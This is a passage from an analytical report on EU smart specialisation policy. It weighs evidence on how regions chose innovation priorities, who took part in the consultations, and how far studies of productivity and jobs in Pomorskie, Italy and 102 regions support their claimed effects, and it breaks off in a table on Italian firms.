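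The two groups also asked different questions. Deegan and colleagues tested whether relatedness affected the odds at all, and their 128 regions and 66 industries make more than 8,000 pairs, enough to detect a slight preference. Marrocu and colleagues measured how far each region fell short of its best possible list. A region can slightly favour related sectors and still fall well short of that list, and the averages of 0.354 and 0.345 fit both findings.

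### Long lists and popular headings

If regions did not choose mainly by their strengths, they may have copied one another. In *How ‘Smart’ Are Smart Specialization Strategies?*, Di Cataldo, Monastiriotis and Rodríguez-Pose examined 244 national and regional strategies and found information services in 69 per cent of them, computer programming in 68 per cent and human health in 67 per cent. Many strategies also had very long lists of priorities. Navarra, in northern Spain, named 88 scientific fields.

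Worse-governed regions tended to name more sectors. The paper's estimates imply that a region in the best-governed quarter would name six or seven fewer sectors than one in the worst-governed quarter, if both had the same number of broad headings. Income growth, education and patents had little consistent connection with the number of sectors named.

Di Cataldo and colleagues conclude that regions' strategies to a large extent mimic those of neighbouring areas. Their evidence is weaker than the wording suggests, because they tested the *number* of priorities and not the subjects. Regions whose neighbours had long lists tended to have long lists too, except among the best-governed quarter of regions. Copying could cause that pattern, but so could a national ministry that gave every region the same instructions. Di Cataldo and colleagues also mention that neighbours may have similar needs.

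Deegan and colleagues found that a region's odds of choosing an industry were about 4 per cent higher if another region in the same country had chosen it. Choices by adjoining regions had no significant effect. They could not tell whether the same-country pattern came from copying or from conditions that regions in the same country share.

Sörvik and Kleibrink (2015), in *Mapping Innovation Priorities and Specialisation Patterns in Europe*, expected to find copying but did not. They classified each priority by the research skills it needed, the market it aimed at and the EU objective it served. Among 1,076 priorities they found 480 combinations, and the most common, in sustainable energy, made up only 5.4 per cent of the priorities. They may have missed some copying, because such a fine classification makes exact matches rare and many of the strategies were still drafts.

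Regions' choices did cluster around popular headings such as energy, health and information technology, many of which resembled the EU's own objectives. EU rules required regions to spend some of their money on digital technology and the low-carbon economy. Because they shared a funder, regions could end up with the same headings without looking at each other's strategies.

Sörvik and Kleibrink also report a weak connection between priorities and data on firms, jobs and patents. The finding adds little because they compared totals for the whole EU, which could match perfectly even if every region strong in food chose energy and every region strong in energy chose food.

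The strategies for 2021–2027 raised the question of copying again. *Surface Rationality and Deep Mimicry* (Pylak, Gergont and colleagues, 2026) compared 470 energy priorities in 236 regions with each region's scientific publications and research projects on 112 energy topics. It found that 40.3 per cent of the priorities, typically ones such as hydrogen and offshore wind, fell outside both the region's proven strengths and closely related fields. The obligation to consult was in force by then but did not prevent such choices.

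Pylak and colleagues attribute the gap to mimicry, but they infer the copying from the gap and did not observe it directly. A region might choose hydrogen because Germany did, because EU climate policy favours it, or because a local gas company asked for it. The researchers also report that regions left 93 per cent of their potential untapped, but this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Regions chose about two energy priorities each, so most potential was bound to go unused, as intended under a policy of selecting a few fields.

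### From the list to the money

A long list of priorities does little harm if officials are selective when they hand out the money. Gianelle, Guzzo and Mieszkowski (2019), in *Smart Specialisation from Concept to Practice*, checked whether they were. They first read all 39 strategies in Italy and Poland. Nearly every strategy divided a few broad priorities into narrower ones. The Polish region of Łódź had six priorities at the top level and 459 at the lowest. Counted at the lowest level, the two countries had thousands of priorities between them.

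Gianelle and colleagues then examined 285 calls for proposals, the notices that invite organisations to apply for grants, from seven countries between 2014 and 2016. In 231 calls, only projects that fitted a priority could apply, and another seven gave such projects preference. The remaining 47 ignored the priorities. But 94.5 per cent of the 238 calls that used the priorities covered all of them at once, with the same grants, rules and deadlines for each. An applicant had to fit only one priority, which was easy when the list covered most of the economy. They conclude that regions tended to circumvent the selectivity that the policy was based on.

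Hellinga, Bachtrögler-Unger and colleagues found in *Beyond the Blueprint* that regions prioritised a broad range of technologies, with a tilt towards those related to their existing capabilities, and that funding then followed those capabilities more closely than the priorities had. Officials may have chosen more carefully once money was involved, or established firms and universities may have written the strongest applications. If the second explanation is right, incumbents did not need to influence the list of priorities, because a broad list left the real decision to a competition in which they had the advantage.

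### Does capture explain the choices?

On the whole, the regions did not show the excessive support for existing strengths that capture by incumbents would produce. Their lists contained only slightly more existing specialisms than random lists would have, and many regions chose sectors far from anything they did well. Deegan and colleagues also tested whether regions favoured industries that employed a large share of their workers, since such industries can afford to lobby and their employees vote. Industry size had no significant effect.

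Making tourism a priority looks a lot like capture, but a 2021 study by Biagi, Brandano and Ortega-Argilés, cited by Marrocu and colleagues, found no relationship between the concentration of tourism in a region and the choice of tourism as a priority. Sörvik and Kleibrink had noticed how many innovation strategies included tourism, and suspected that regions wanted to go on subsidising their existing tourist industries. If they were right, regions with a lot of tourism should have been the ones to choose it.

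The results on government quality also count against the simple version of capture. Marrocu and colleagues found that regions with weaker governments chose priorities further from their existing strengths. If simple capture were at work, those regions should have stayed closest to their strengths, because weak governments should find it hardest to resist the dominant local industry.

However, these tests could miss some kinds of capture. Employment data identify industries that are unusually large in a region, but some powerful incumbents are large everywhere. Every region has hospitals, and most have a university. Human health was the most popular sector in Marrocu and colleagues' data, chosen by 134 of 169 regions, and 56 per cent of the strategies that Di Cataldo and colleagues examined included scientific research and development. These choices could reflect an ageing population and sensible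 planning, or who had the staff to attend the workshops. The sectors are also too broad to show whether a priority was written around one software company's product.

A good match does not rule out capture either, because the policy's goals can match what incumbents want. The Basque Country is one of 15 regions that Marrocu and colleagues single out for doing well on both of their tests. But Morgan described a small policy circle there, so a closed group can produce a list that fits the local economy very well.

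Marrocu and colleagues offer another version of capture, in which a weak government gives in to many local interests and lengthens its list to satisfy each one. Di Cataldo and colleagues similarly suspect a "something for everybody" logic behind the longest lists. This could explain why worse-governed regions named more sectors, but so could a shortage of analysts, which would leave a government with no basis for excluding any. Evidence that lists grew longer as more groups took part would support the capture explanation, but none of these studies has data on the number of participants.

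Officials also had reason to write broad lists even when no one lobbied them. Firms could generally get the EU's innovation grants only if their sector was on the list, and regions had to spend their allocations by 2023. Choosing twenty broad fields instead of three narrow ones reduced the risk of having too few good applicants and let officials fund almost any decent project without offending anyone. Gianelle and colleagues list this incentive alongside lobbying, political reward, fear of risk and weak administration, but do not claim to know which mattered most.

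The pressure to spend seems to best explain why the lists were so broad and the calls so uniform. An industry that had captured the process would presumably have wanted a narrow list and a call on its own terms, and Gianelle and colleagues found hardly any calls that served a single priority. The advice model also predicts vague priorities when advisers' interests differ from the funder's, but regions had reason to be vague even if every adviser was honest.

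Much of the poor fit was probably due to a lack of data. Deegan and colleagues point out that very few regions had formal tools for measuring relatedness when they wrote their first strategies, and that most of the research on how to choose came later. Regions relied on discussion groups and simple tables of strengths and weaknesses. According to Di Cataldo and colleagues, an earlier study of Italian strategies by Iacobucci and Guzzini found that officials mostly went by intuition and anecdote.

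This finding is awkward for supporters of consultation, because firms were supposed to supply the local knowledge that officials lacked, but the lists were little better than random on relatedness. Officials may not have asked the right firms or used what they heard, or the firms may have known of opportunities that do not appear in employment statistics. Deegan and colleagues allow for some of these explanations, since a discovery process might find a combination that nobody had thought of as related, but they doubt that this explains the general pattern.

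These studies compare finished documents with economic data, so they cannot show whether a firm, a professor, a consultant or a minister proposed a given priority, or which proposals officials rejected. Deegan and colleagues, writing for the Regional Studies Association, say they "can only speculate" about why regions chose as they did. A direct test of capture would need a record of every proposal, including the rejected ones, and who made it. Researchers could then check whether firms' proposals were closer to the firms' own business than other people's proposals were, and whether officials accepted firms' proposals more often.

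## What surveys and case studies show about who was heard

The finished strategies do not record who proposed each priority, so several research groups asked the people who ran the process. They got much the same answer: universities and public research institutes were heavily involved, firms less so, and civil society (such as charities, campaign groups and residents' associations) hardly at all.

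### Who answered

Nearly all the evidence comes from officials describing consultations they organised themselves. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, surveyed the authorities behind the strategies twice. It published the earlier results in *Smart Specialisation at work* (2017). *Entrepreneurial discovery process across Europe* (Perianez-Forte and Wilson, 2021) reports that the later survey received 79 valid replies from 19 countries, all from public officials. That is about two thirds of the authorities by the Centre's count of 120 strategies, or 43 per cent by the auditors' count of 185.

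Kroll (2017), in *The Challenge of Smart Specialisation in less favoured Regions*, describes a 2016 survey by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany. The institute wrote to more than 1,200 policy makers, of whom 179 opened the questionnaire and 113 completed it. The response rate understates participation by region, because many regions had several people on the mailing list and Kroll assumes that colleagues usually agreed on one reply. Kroll estimates that more than half of the authorities that manage EU regional funds took part.

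For its 2025 review, the European Court of Auditors approached 178 national and regional authorities and received replies from 104 of them (58 per cent), in 22 countries. Only the consultancies Prognos and CSIL, working for the Commission, also surveyed people outside government. Their *Smart specialisation 2021-2027* (2025) draws on more than 240 replies but gives no response rate. Even this wider survey probably missed the people who were left out, since someone who wasn't invited to a workshop is unlikely to be on the mailing list for a survey about it.

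### Universities at the front

Kroll asked officials which kinds of organisation had driven the discovery process in their region. Prognos and CSIL later asked how engaged each kind had been and turned the answers into scores. The table gives Kroll's average ranks, where 1 is the highest, and Prognos and CSIL's scores, where a higher number means more engagement. The two surveys' categories of organisation do not match exactly.

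| Group | Average rank, 2016 | Score in more developed regions, 2025 | Score in less developed regions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research | 1.7 | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Cluster organisations and other intermediaries | 2.7 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 3.7 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| Large firms | 4.2 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| Start-ups and future entrepreneurs | 4.8 | – | – |
| Local subsidiaries of multinationals | 5.6 | – | – |
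| Civil society | 6.7 | 1.65 | 1.68 |

Firms were much less engaged than researchers in both surveys, even though the process is called "entrepreneurial". In less developed regions, researchers were about as engaged as the government, which scored 3.26. Cluster organisations, which bring together the firms in one industry, were much weaker there. A small firm with no cluster organisation to represent it has to send its own staff to meetings, and many small firms have nobody to spare.

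Foreign-owned factories are often the most important employers in such places, but their managers rarely took part. Kroll's respondents in southern Europe gave multinational subsidiaries an average rank of 6.6, compared with 4.3 in Germany and its neighbours.

So if anyone captured the process, universities were better placed to do it than industry was. Kroll comes close to saying that they did. In regions with few strong firms, Kroll found universities pursuing their own interests even harder than elsewhere, rather than thinking like entrepreneurs on the firms' behalf, and described the new forums as "arenas of political negotiation, bartering and the promotion of individual interests". This rests partly on further answers that Kroll does not tabulate, and on the judgement of officials, who may have had their own quarrels with the local university. The popularity of scientific research and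 development as a priority fits this account, but it is only suggestive, because a region with few innovative firms could also have good reasons to build up its research base.

Besides their survey, Perianez-Forte and Wilson had 18 case studies from seven countries, which may help explain why some organisations kept taking part. In many of these cases, people named "privileged information about funding calls" as a key incentive. Others spoke of commitment to a common cause. Early notice of a call is most useful to an organisation that depends partly on grants, such as a university, and much less useful to a firm that makes its money from customers. It helps even participants who never influence the list of priorities.

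In the European regions, unlike in AI Forge, the most vocal advisers were often also likely to apply for the funding. A university's advice on which research to fund therefore warrants as much skepticism as a firm's.

### Why civil society was missing

The policy's designers wanted four groups to take part: government, business, researchers and civil society. The auditors found that often only three did. They also cite a 2023 study for the Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians, which described civil society's participation as extremely rare. In Kroll's survey, only banks and venture capital funds ranked lower than civil society, and Prognos and CSIL found that it ranked last in both rich and poor regions. Kroll found somewhat more civil society involvement in eastern and south-eastern Europe.

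Officials may not have invited these groups, or the groups may not have come, and there is some evidence for both. Perianez-Forte and Wilson found that authorities made little use of brochures, magazines or published figures to inform the wider public. *Discovery processes for transformative innovation policy* (Laranja, Perianez-Forte and Reimeris, 2022), a review of earlier research, adds that many people willing to take part lack the skills and resources to contribute fully.

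Surveys establish that these groups were absent, but not how their absence affected the priorities, because nobody knows what they would have proposed. They might have named the same fields as everyone else. The problems most likely to have been left out are those that no organisation earns money from solving. Kroll makes a related point about start-ups, which were also missing and whose views often contradict those of the established organisations that attended.

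### After the strategy was written

Participation also fell from stage to stage. Prognos and CSIL found that stakeholders took an active part in 85 per cent of strategies while regions were setting priorities, 54 per cent during implementation, and 32 per cent during monitoring and evaluation. Some of the drop may reflect timing, since regions had less to evaluate by 2025 than they will have later, but the new rules required cooperation throughout the period. At every stage, officials and researchers participated most and civil society least.

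The Joint Research Centre had been more positive in 2017, reporting in *Smart Specialisation at work* that authorities often set up ways to keep people involved after choosing the priorities. Both findings can be true, because a working group can exist on paper after most of its members have stopped coming.

In Extremadura, 600 people helped make the region's first strategy, but participation declined from 2017, when the region was carrying it out. European Court of Auditors staff who visited the region learned that many people had taken part because they expected a radical increase in research and innovation funding. By then, the authorities had created a working group for each of the five priority areas. The groups ended up working in isolation and did not systematically look for projects that spanned more than one area. For 2021–2027, the region introduced open online platforms to bring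 people back together.

Extremadura did almost everything the guidance asked for at the start, and with far more people than most regions could gather. Its difficulty came from later dividing them into separate groups by field, which kept apart the knowledge the process was meant to combine. Such a group also has little reason to propose dropping its own field from the list of priorities. Nobody has shown that groups in Extremadura protected their fields in this way, but it is one way priorities can become fixed without any lobbying.

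The timing of the decline matters because the lists were so broad that officials made most of the real choices later, when they selected projects. By then, many of the people who might have objected were no longer involved.

Consultation also took place mostly through discussion. About 85 per cent of the authorities that Prognos and CSIL surveyed used workshops and thematic working groups, which can only collect opinions about an idea. The same share thought that pilot projects, which show whether an idea works, were the most effective tool, yet only 17 per cent had run one.

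### What the approval figures are worth

According to the auditors, 97 per cent of respondents to the Joint Research Centre's 2017 survey called the discovery process a positive experience, and 93 per cent said it had helped to identify priorities. Supporters of consultation could fairly point out that this is unusually high approval for a government procedure from the officials who carry it out.

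But the officials were assessing their own work, and they were reporting to a branch of the Commission, which checks whether strategies meet the conditions for funding. Satisfaction with a consultation is also a poor guide to the quality of its results. If a process gave its regular participants what they wanted, they and the officials would probably be content, but the people who never took part and the taxpayers who funded it would have grounds for complaint.

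The 93 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the lists, which were little better than random on relatedness, though the process may have improved them in some other way.

When the auditors asked how demanding the process was, 46 per cent of the authorities that answered said it was very or extremely demanding, and 39 per cent said it was slightly demanding or not demanding at all. If all 104 respondents answered this question, about 48 found the process very or extremely demanding. The share among all 178 authorities could then be anything from 27 to 69 per cent, depending on the 74 that did not reply. Authorities too stretched to run a consultation may also have been too stretched to fill in the questionnaire, in which case 46 per cent is too low.

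More than two thirds of those who struggled were in regions with weaker innovation records. Such regions make up about 56 per cent of those on the Commission's scoreboard, so they were somewhat over-represented among those who struggled, if they answered at the same rate as the rest. Some officials in thinly populated regions said their regions were too small, with few firms to consult, weak links with universities and too few staff to analyse what people told them. This supports Morgan's suspicion that the exercise would be too demanding for the regions that most needed it.

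Most respondents nevertheless told the European Court of Auditors (2025) that they found smart specialisation useful. An earlier survey, for the Commission's 2018 proposals, found that satisfaction was highest in the countries with the strongest innovation records. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, 80 per cent of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the costs. The auditors note that this fits poorly with the founders' hope that the policy would most help less advanced regions.

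None of this evidence measures capture, and the surveys cannot show how common it was or what harm it did. Perianez-Forte and Wilson asked five questions about the discovery process, covering the tools used, the quality of engagement, who took part, what they contributed and how well it worked. They did not ask who had first proposed a priority or which proposals officials had turned down. Asking officials outright whether an interest group had captured them would not help much, because an official who has come to share an industry's outlook will not see it as capture.

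### Priorities that came before the consultation

Case studies can show more about an actual decision, though no single region is typical. Laranja and colleagues found that the process differed greatly between places, depending on local institutions, culture and past experience with innovation policy. In *Governance of the territorial entrepreneurial discovery process*, Aranguren, Magro and colleagues (2019) studied eight regions and expected the conditions that shaped the first strategies to keep shaping later ones.

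The best-documented example is the Basque Country, one of the regions whose choices fitted its economy well. *Implementing RIS3* (Aranguren, Morgan and Wilson, 2016) draws on interviews with 35 people from government, business and research who had worked on the region's strategy. It reports that three priorities were "very clear from the outset": advanced manufacturing, energy, and biosciences and health. The government already had strategies for all three. After the priorities had been chosen, its industrial development agency devised a framework that placed each activity in a triangle of industrial capability, scientific capability and market opportunity, so that officials could justify the choices with data.

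The government kept control of the drafting and did not open it widely. It consulted firms and other organisations partly through private talks with individual departments, and Aranguren and colleagues found little sign of civil society involvement. Officials were reluctant to hold another big consultation because they felt people were tired of consultations and little new would emerge. *Tools for improving RIS3 governance*, a later set of slides by Aranguren, describes the region's way of identifying priorities as "mainly top down". Firms and researchers had more say afterwards, in steering groups that looked for specific projects within each priority.

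The officials had consulted widely on the previous plan, so they may have been right that another consultation would add little. But they could only have known what the regular participants would say, and any surprises would have come from people who had not taken part before.

Nothing in this account shows that a firm steered the choice. However, Basque industrial policy had centred on clusters of firms since the 1990s, and the new strategy built on that policy. A company that had helped to shape the policy twenty years earlier would not have needed to attend a meeting in 2013 to influence the strategy. Most of the surveys record little more than who attended, so they cannot detect this kind of influence. The fact that the priorities persisted is also consistent with lock-in theory, although a region will sensibly keep priorities that have served it well.

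There are also signs of independence. While writing the strategy, the government was reorganising the region's crowded network of research and technology organisations to reduce the number of categories and tie funding to each category's purpose. Some of the organisations resisted, and people involved called the process difficult and stressful, so a fully captured government is unlikely to have started it.

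The three researchers had ties to the strategy. The president's department, which had led the second half of the drafting, commissioned their report. Aranguren and Wilson worked at Orkestra, a competitiveness institute that had advised on the strategy, and an earlier assessment by Morgan had helped to prompt it. These ties gave them reason to be favorable, so their account of a closed drafting process is more believable than praise would have been.

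Prognos and CSIL's *Assessment of smart specialisation* (2025), a set of case studies, reports that Upper Austria had earlier tried to make life sciences a priority, although the field did not match the region's strengths. It treats this as a warning against adopting EU themes from the top down. The region made a poor choice without pressure from a local lobby, and a frank talk with local firms might have prevented it.

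### How newcomers got in

The Basque strategy did bring in some new participants, all from within government. The industry department led the work in 2013. When it consulted the education and health departments, officials realised that they needed to involve more departments, and the region's science council gave the coordination to the president's department. The new working group included education, health and the treasury. This was a real change for a priority like biosciences and health, because a health department knows what patients and hospitals need, while an industry department mostly hears from those who want to sell to them.

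Slovenia went further by setting up new Strategic Research and Innovation Partnerships between public bodies and companies. Prognos and CSIL class them among the reforms that a smart specialisation strategy itself prompted. But a new body can still be made up of participants who were already involved.

Start-ups were heard more in some parts of Europe than in others. In Kroll's survey, officials in southern Europe ranked them higher, at 4.3 on average, than officials in south-eastern Europe did, at 6.7. Central Europe was close to the south at 4.5, although Kroll treats the south as the only region where start-ups did well.

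Broad priorities seem to make it easier to get people to take part. Czech officials told Prognos and CSIL that companies and research institutions at first engaged more readily with general priorities, such as skills and public research, than with priorities for particular industries. A general priority threatens nobody's funding, but for the same reason it does little to settle where the money should go.

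The auditors found the widest reach in Bavaria, where a government-funded agency, Bayern Innovativ, connects about 7,000 businesses through its energy cluster alone. Research by the Joint Research Centre suggests that intermediaries like this can help keep people involved after the strategy is written. But Bayern Innovativ had been running clusters since 2006, long before the EU asked any region for a strategy, while a poor region starting from nothing in 2013 had about a year to find its participants.

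## How the chosen priorities performed

Several groups of economists have studied what happened to productivity, output and jobs after regions chose their priorities. Knowing who took part isn't enough to judge whether a region chose well, because a few officials may pick more successful fields than a large group of stakeholders.

### Why results are hard to judge

Regions were supposed to choose promising industries, so many of those they chose would have grown without any help. *The Impact of Smart Specialization Strategies in Pomorskie*, a World Bank study by Di Cataldo, Marć and colleagues, provides the clearest example, from the Polish region around Gdańsk. Before the policy began, industries there that later received smart specialisation money had been growing by about 1 per cent a year, while industries that never received any, in Pomorskie and the rest of Poland, had been shrinking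 by about 2 per cent. (Growth here is in *value added*, the value of a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys in.) The chosen industries would therefore have been ahead in 2020 even if the money had achieved nothing.

The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels. If output in a chosen industry rises from 100 to 120 and output in a similar industry that nobody chose rises from 80 to 92, the first has grown by 20 per cent and the second by 15, so the method attributes 5 percentage points of growth to the policy. This works only if the two industries would have grown at the same rate without the policy. If officials chose an industry because they correctly expected its growth to speed up anyway, the method would wrongly attribute that extra growth to the policy.

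The European Court of Auditors found that the projects the EU's regional fund paid for in 2014–2020 generally matched the strategies' priorities. In Tuscany, most of the firms that received funding worked in sectors the strategy named, according to IRPET (2023), the region's economic research institute. These matches were easy to achieve because the lists were so broad. A lot of EU money also went to firms outside the strategies. In Pomorskie, only 28 per cent of the 3,542 EU-funded projects that firms began in 2014–2020 came under smart specialisation. Being named a priority therefore did not guarantee an industry much funding, and an industry left off the list could still do well from another EU programme.

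Because the policy covered every region, researchers can only compare regions that named an industry with regions that did not, or compare funded firms with unfunded ones.

### Productivity in 102 regions

The broadest study, *Turning technological relatedness into industrial strategy* by Lo Conte, Mina and Rocchetta, covers 102 regions in ten countries from 2009 to 2019. It tests whether naming a manufacturing industry as a priority raised the growth of labour productivity (value added per hour worked). The Commission's database held 196 strategies, but for 94 of them the researchers lacked some of the other data they needed. The sample includes Czechia and Romania but not Poland or most of the rest of eastern Europe.

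Regions in the sample typically named four manufacturing industries, and 75 of the 102 regions named food, more than any other industry. Lo Conte and colleagues combined related industries into groups and analysed seven of these groups. For each group, they compared the change in productivity growth after 2013 in regions that had named it with the change in regions that had not.

In a simple comparison, three of the seven groups showed small gains. Lo Conte and colleagues then added *fixed effects*, which account for permanent differences between regions and for shocks that hit every region in the same year. None of the gains remained statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the policy had no average effect.

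That conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support. When the researchers added fixed effects, the estimated gains hardly changed but the margins of error grew, partly because the calculation no longer treated one region's results in different years as independent. For food, the estimated gain was 0.2 percentage points a year, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 0.6 to a gain of about 1. The comparison therefore could not rule out a gain of 1 point, which would have been excellent when average growth was only 2.1 per cent a year.

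Regional productivity is also an imprecise measure of changes in one industry. If an industry produces 3 per cent of a region's output, and being on the list makes its firms 10 per cent more productive over six years, the region's productivity would rise by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.05 percentage points a year. No study of this kind could detect that. The result is still evidence against any claim that naming an industry transformed a region's economy, as some of the policy's supporters had hoped it would.

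### Did choices that fitted local strengths do better?

Lo Conte and colleagues then asked whether the policy worked where regions chose industries close to what they could already do. They measured relatedness from patents, by checking how often a region's inventions had uses in several industries. The results were very different from those of the first analysis.

| Industry group | Extra growth a year, ordinary comparison | Extra growth a year, where the choice followed relatedness |
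|---|---|---|
| Agro-food | 0.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Components and machinery | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Materials | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Wood and paper | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Health | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Light industries | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Automotive | 0.1 | 3.8 |

All the figures in the last column are statistically significant, but none in the middle column are. Lo Conte and colleagues conclude that smart specialisation was very effective when regions followed relatedness. If they are right, this would be the most favourable finding on the policy in the literature, so the method deserves a close look.

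The last column comes from a technique called an *instrumental variable*. If the Commission had drawn lots in 2013 and urged the winning regions to put food on their lists, the draw would have been the instrument. Some winners would have ignored the advice, and some losers would have chosen food anyway. But the draw could have affected productivity only by changing the lists, so any later gap in growth between winners and losers must have come from the lists. Researchers could calculate the effect of choosing food by dividing that gap by the difference between the shares of winners and losers that chose it.

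Lo Conte and colleagues used relatedness as a substitute for a random draw, which they did not have. They found that a region at the top of the relatedness scale for an industry was about 16 percentage points more likely to name it as a priority than a region at the bottom. They used this pattern, along with each region's country and the type of industry, to predict how likely each region was to name each industry. Then they checked whether growth picked up more after 2013 in regions with a higher predicted chance.

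Unlike a lottery, relatedness can itself raise productivity. Lo Conte and colleagues cite earlier studies that link related industries with faster growth, higher productivity and more jobs. Some of these, including work by Mina and Rocchetta themselves, found that regions with related technologies recover better from crises. Much of Europe was in a financial and debt crisis before 2013 and was recovering afterwards, so regions with high relatedness might have pulled ahead after 2013 even without smart specialisation. Fixed effects do not solve this, because they remove only differences that stay constant over time.

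The technique also magnifies any such error. Suppose the policy did nothing, but the most related regions recovered 1 point a year faster. In its simplest form, the method divides that 1 point by 0.16, the difference relatedness made to the choice, giving an estimate that naming the industry raised growth by about 6 points. The figures in the last column are about that size.

The estimates are also too large to be believable. Adding 6.7 points to average growth of 2.1 per cent would quadruple it. Lo Conte and colleagues estimated the effect of each industry group separately, so if the effects added up, a region that named food, components and materials because they suited it would gain 19.5 points a year. A further test, using total output instead of productivity, implies that naming a single group raised a region's growth by 12 to 17 points a year. No European region has grown like that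 because of an innovation strategy. The seven estimates probably all reflect some advantage shared by the regions with high predicted chances. Lo Conte and colleagues mention that the predictions for different industries are highly correlated, which fits this explanation.

Differences between countries are one possible explanation. The predicted chance of naming an industry depends partly on the region's country, but the published equation for growth doesn't account for countries speeding up at different times. If regions in one country named many industries and that country also recovered strongly, the estimated effect of the lists would include that recovery. Lo Conte and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times, leaving out a different country each time, and the results held. One country is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result, though several could have contributed.

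The instrument is also rather weak. Economists often want a statistic called *F* to exceed 10 before they trust an instrument, because a weak one produces erratic estimates. Lo Conte and colleagues report an *F* of 16.7, but that figure describes the whole prediction, including the part that comes from countries and types of industry. For relatedness alone, their published figures imply an *F* of about 9. That is only slightly below 10 and wouldn't matter much without the other problems.

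Lo Conte and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their results "do not represent a strictly causal estimation". They show that regions whose technologies were closely related tended to grow faster after 2013. This gives some support to the idea that regions should build on what they have, but it does not show that writing a related industry into a strategy made that industry more productive.

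The study provides even less evidence about consultation, because Lo Conte and colleagues had no data on how any region reached its choices. They treated a choice as the result of an entrepreneurial discovery process that followed relatedness if the chosen industry was related to the region's technology. A minister's choice of a related industry would therefore count as entrepreneurial discovery even if the minister consulted no one, while a choice based on a local engineer's idea for an unrelated industry would not.

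### What the money did in Pomorskie

The World Bank study of Pomorskie is narrower, but it deals more directly with who chose the priorities. Pomorskie held an open competition in which partnerships of firms and researchers submitted proposals, an international panel judged them, and the regional government facilitated. Two of the four winning priorities were traditional strengths (port and offshore technology, and interactive information technology), and two were new (energy-saving technology, and medical technology for diseases of ageing). According to earlier work that Di Cataldo and colleagues cite, most Polish regions did nothing similar. Many listed every technology they could think of, or chose from the top down to support industries that were already leading.

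Di Cataldo also worked on the study of long lists in 244 strategies. For this study, the team had records of every EU grant to Polish firms and official data on firms with more than nine employees. Privacy rules prevented them from seeing individual firms, so they worked with 84 industries in each of Poland's 16 regions. Some of these industries grouped unlike activities. The one that received the most money from Pomorskie's own programme combined scientific research with advertising and veterinary practices.

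The researchers used two methods, difference-in-differences and *synthetic control*. For the second, they took unfunded industries from other Polish regions and weighted them so that their weighted average closely tracked Pomorskie's funded industries from 2008 to 2014. They then checked whether the two diverged once funding began in 2015.

By 2020, the funded industries had 15.6 per cent more value added than the twin, a 22.9 per cent higher wage bill and 7 per cent more full-time employment. Difference-in-differences gave similar results, with value added up to 16.4 per cent higher and employment up to 7.5 per cent higher. The study's summary features the 16.4 per cent figure, which is the highest of four estimates and the least certain. The others work out to about 9, 11 and 15 per cent.

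The study's tables show no significant gain in labour productivity under either method, in any version, although its introduction mentions a marginal gain of 5 per cent. The funded industries produced more mainly because they employed more people. Di Cataldo and colleagues suggest that it was too early to see a larger effect, since payments rose from €3.7 million in 2015 to €74 million in 2020, and most projects had only just begun or finished. Some grants may also have gone to products nearly ready to sell, which would raise sales without making anyone more efficient.

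Smart specialisation is an innovation policy, and a grant that only makes a firm bigger has not clearly produced any innovation. The study had no data on patents or new products, so it can't show whether the grants led to innovation. For a region with high unemployment, though, more jobs might be reason enough to call the policy a success.

Di Cataldo and colleagues also calculate that each euro of funding produced €13.20 of extra value added. The funded industries' total value added for 2015–2020 was €38.8 billion, and they estimated that it would have been €35.0 billion without the funding. The difference, €3.75 billion, is about 13.2 times the €284 million of funding. The summary misprints the result as €13.2 billion for every euro.

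This ratio looks much too high. The funding amounted to about 0.7 per cent of the industries' value added over those six years, yet the calculation implies that it raised value added by 11 per cent. The calculation includes gains from 2015, when firms had received almost nothing. It also includes the growth of every firm in an industry, although in 2020 only about 15 per cent of firms had money from the national programme and 6 per cent from the regional one. Some of the extra value added is wages for people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

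A more likely explanation is that the comparison overstates Pomorskie's performance. The artificial twin consists of industries in which no firm in the region won a smart specialisation grant, and such industries may well have had poor prospects. Matching on past growth cannot correct for this if applicants and officials could predict growth. Computer programming received the most money, €46.8 million, and was one of four industries that showed a clear gain when analysed individually, but Gdańsk was already becoming one of Poland's main centres for information technology. The data also end in the first year of the pandemic, which affected some industries far more than others.

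Even if the gains are real, most of them cannot be credited to the competition for priorities. The regional government never paid out more than about €9 million in a year. Nearly all the other funding came from a national programme with 18 priorities, which the Polish government had drawn up separately. All four of Pomorskie's priorities had counterparts on the national list, so the effects of the two programmes are hard to separate. The team tried to isolate the regional effect by looking at the 22 industries that received regional money. By 2020 their value added was 9 per cent higher than the twin's and their employment 10 per cent higher, but 19 of the 22 had also received national money. The three that had only regional money showed no gain, though they received too little for one to be expected.

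Di Cataldo and colleagues write that smart specialisation, with its "bottom-up approach and engagement of local stakeholders, can be successful". But they compare industries that got money with industries that did not, and they say in a footnote that their method cannot show whether the same money would have done better or worse under the earlier way of allocating it. Their study is decent evidence that the grants helped firms to expand, but weak evidence about whether stakeholders should choose where grants go.

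### Priority and other projects in Italy

*Smart Strategies, Smarter Performance* (Serafini, Marrocu and Paci, 2024), a study of Italian firms, comes closest to comparing priority projects with other projects. This working paper from CRENoS, a research centre in Sardinia, started with 138,845 projects that the EU's regional fund supported in Italy. Removing public bodies, firms with several grants and firms without usable accounts left 22,086 firms with one project each. Just over a fifth of the projects fell under a smart specialisation priority.

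The researchers also identified projects that used what Europeans call Industry 4.0, the linking of machines, sensors and software in production. They used the official headings and searched project descriptions for terms such as "robotics" and "machine learning". They then sorted all the projects into four groups, according to whether they were digital in this sense and whether they fell within the priorities.

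Every firm in the study had won a grant. Serafini and colleagues compared firms that had received all their money with firms that had not yet received any. This is better than comparing winners with firms that never applied, because the winners all passed the same sort of test. The comparison is still imperfect because a firm in trouble may finish its project late and so get its money late.

The table shows the estimated rise in value added after full payment, converted to approximate percentages. The comparison firms come from the same group in the first column and from all four groups in the second. "Unclear" means the figure is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

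| Type of project | Compared with unpaid firms in the same group | Compared with unpaid firms in all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, within a priority | 30% (unclear) | 54% |
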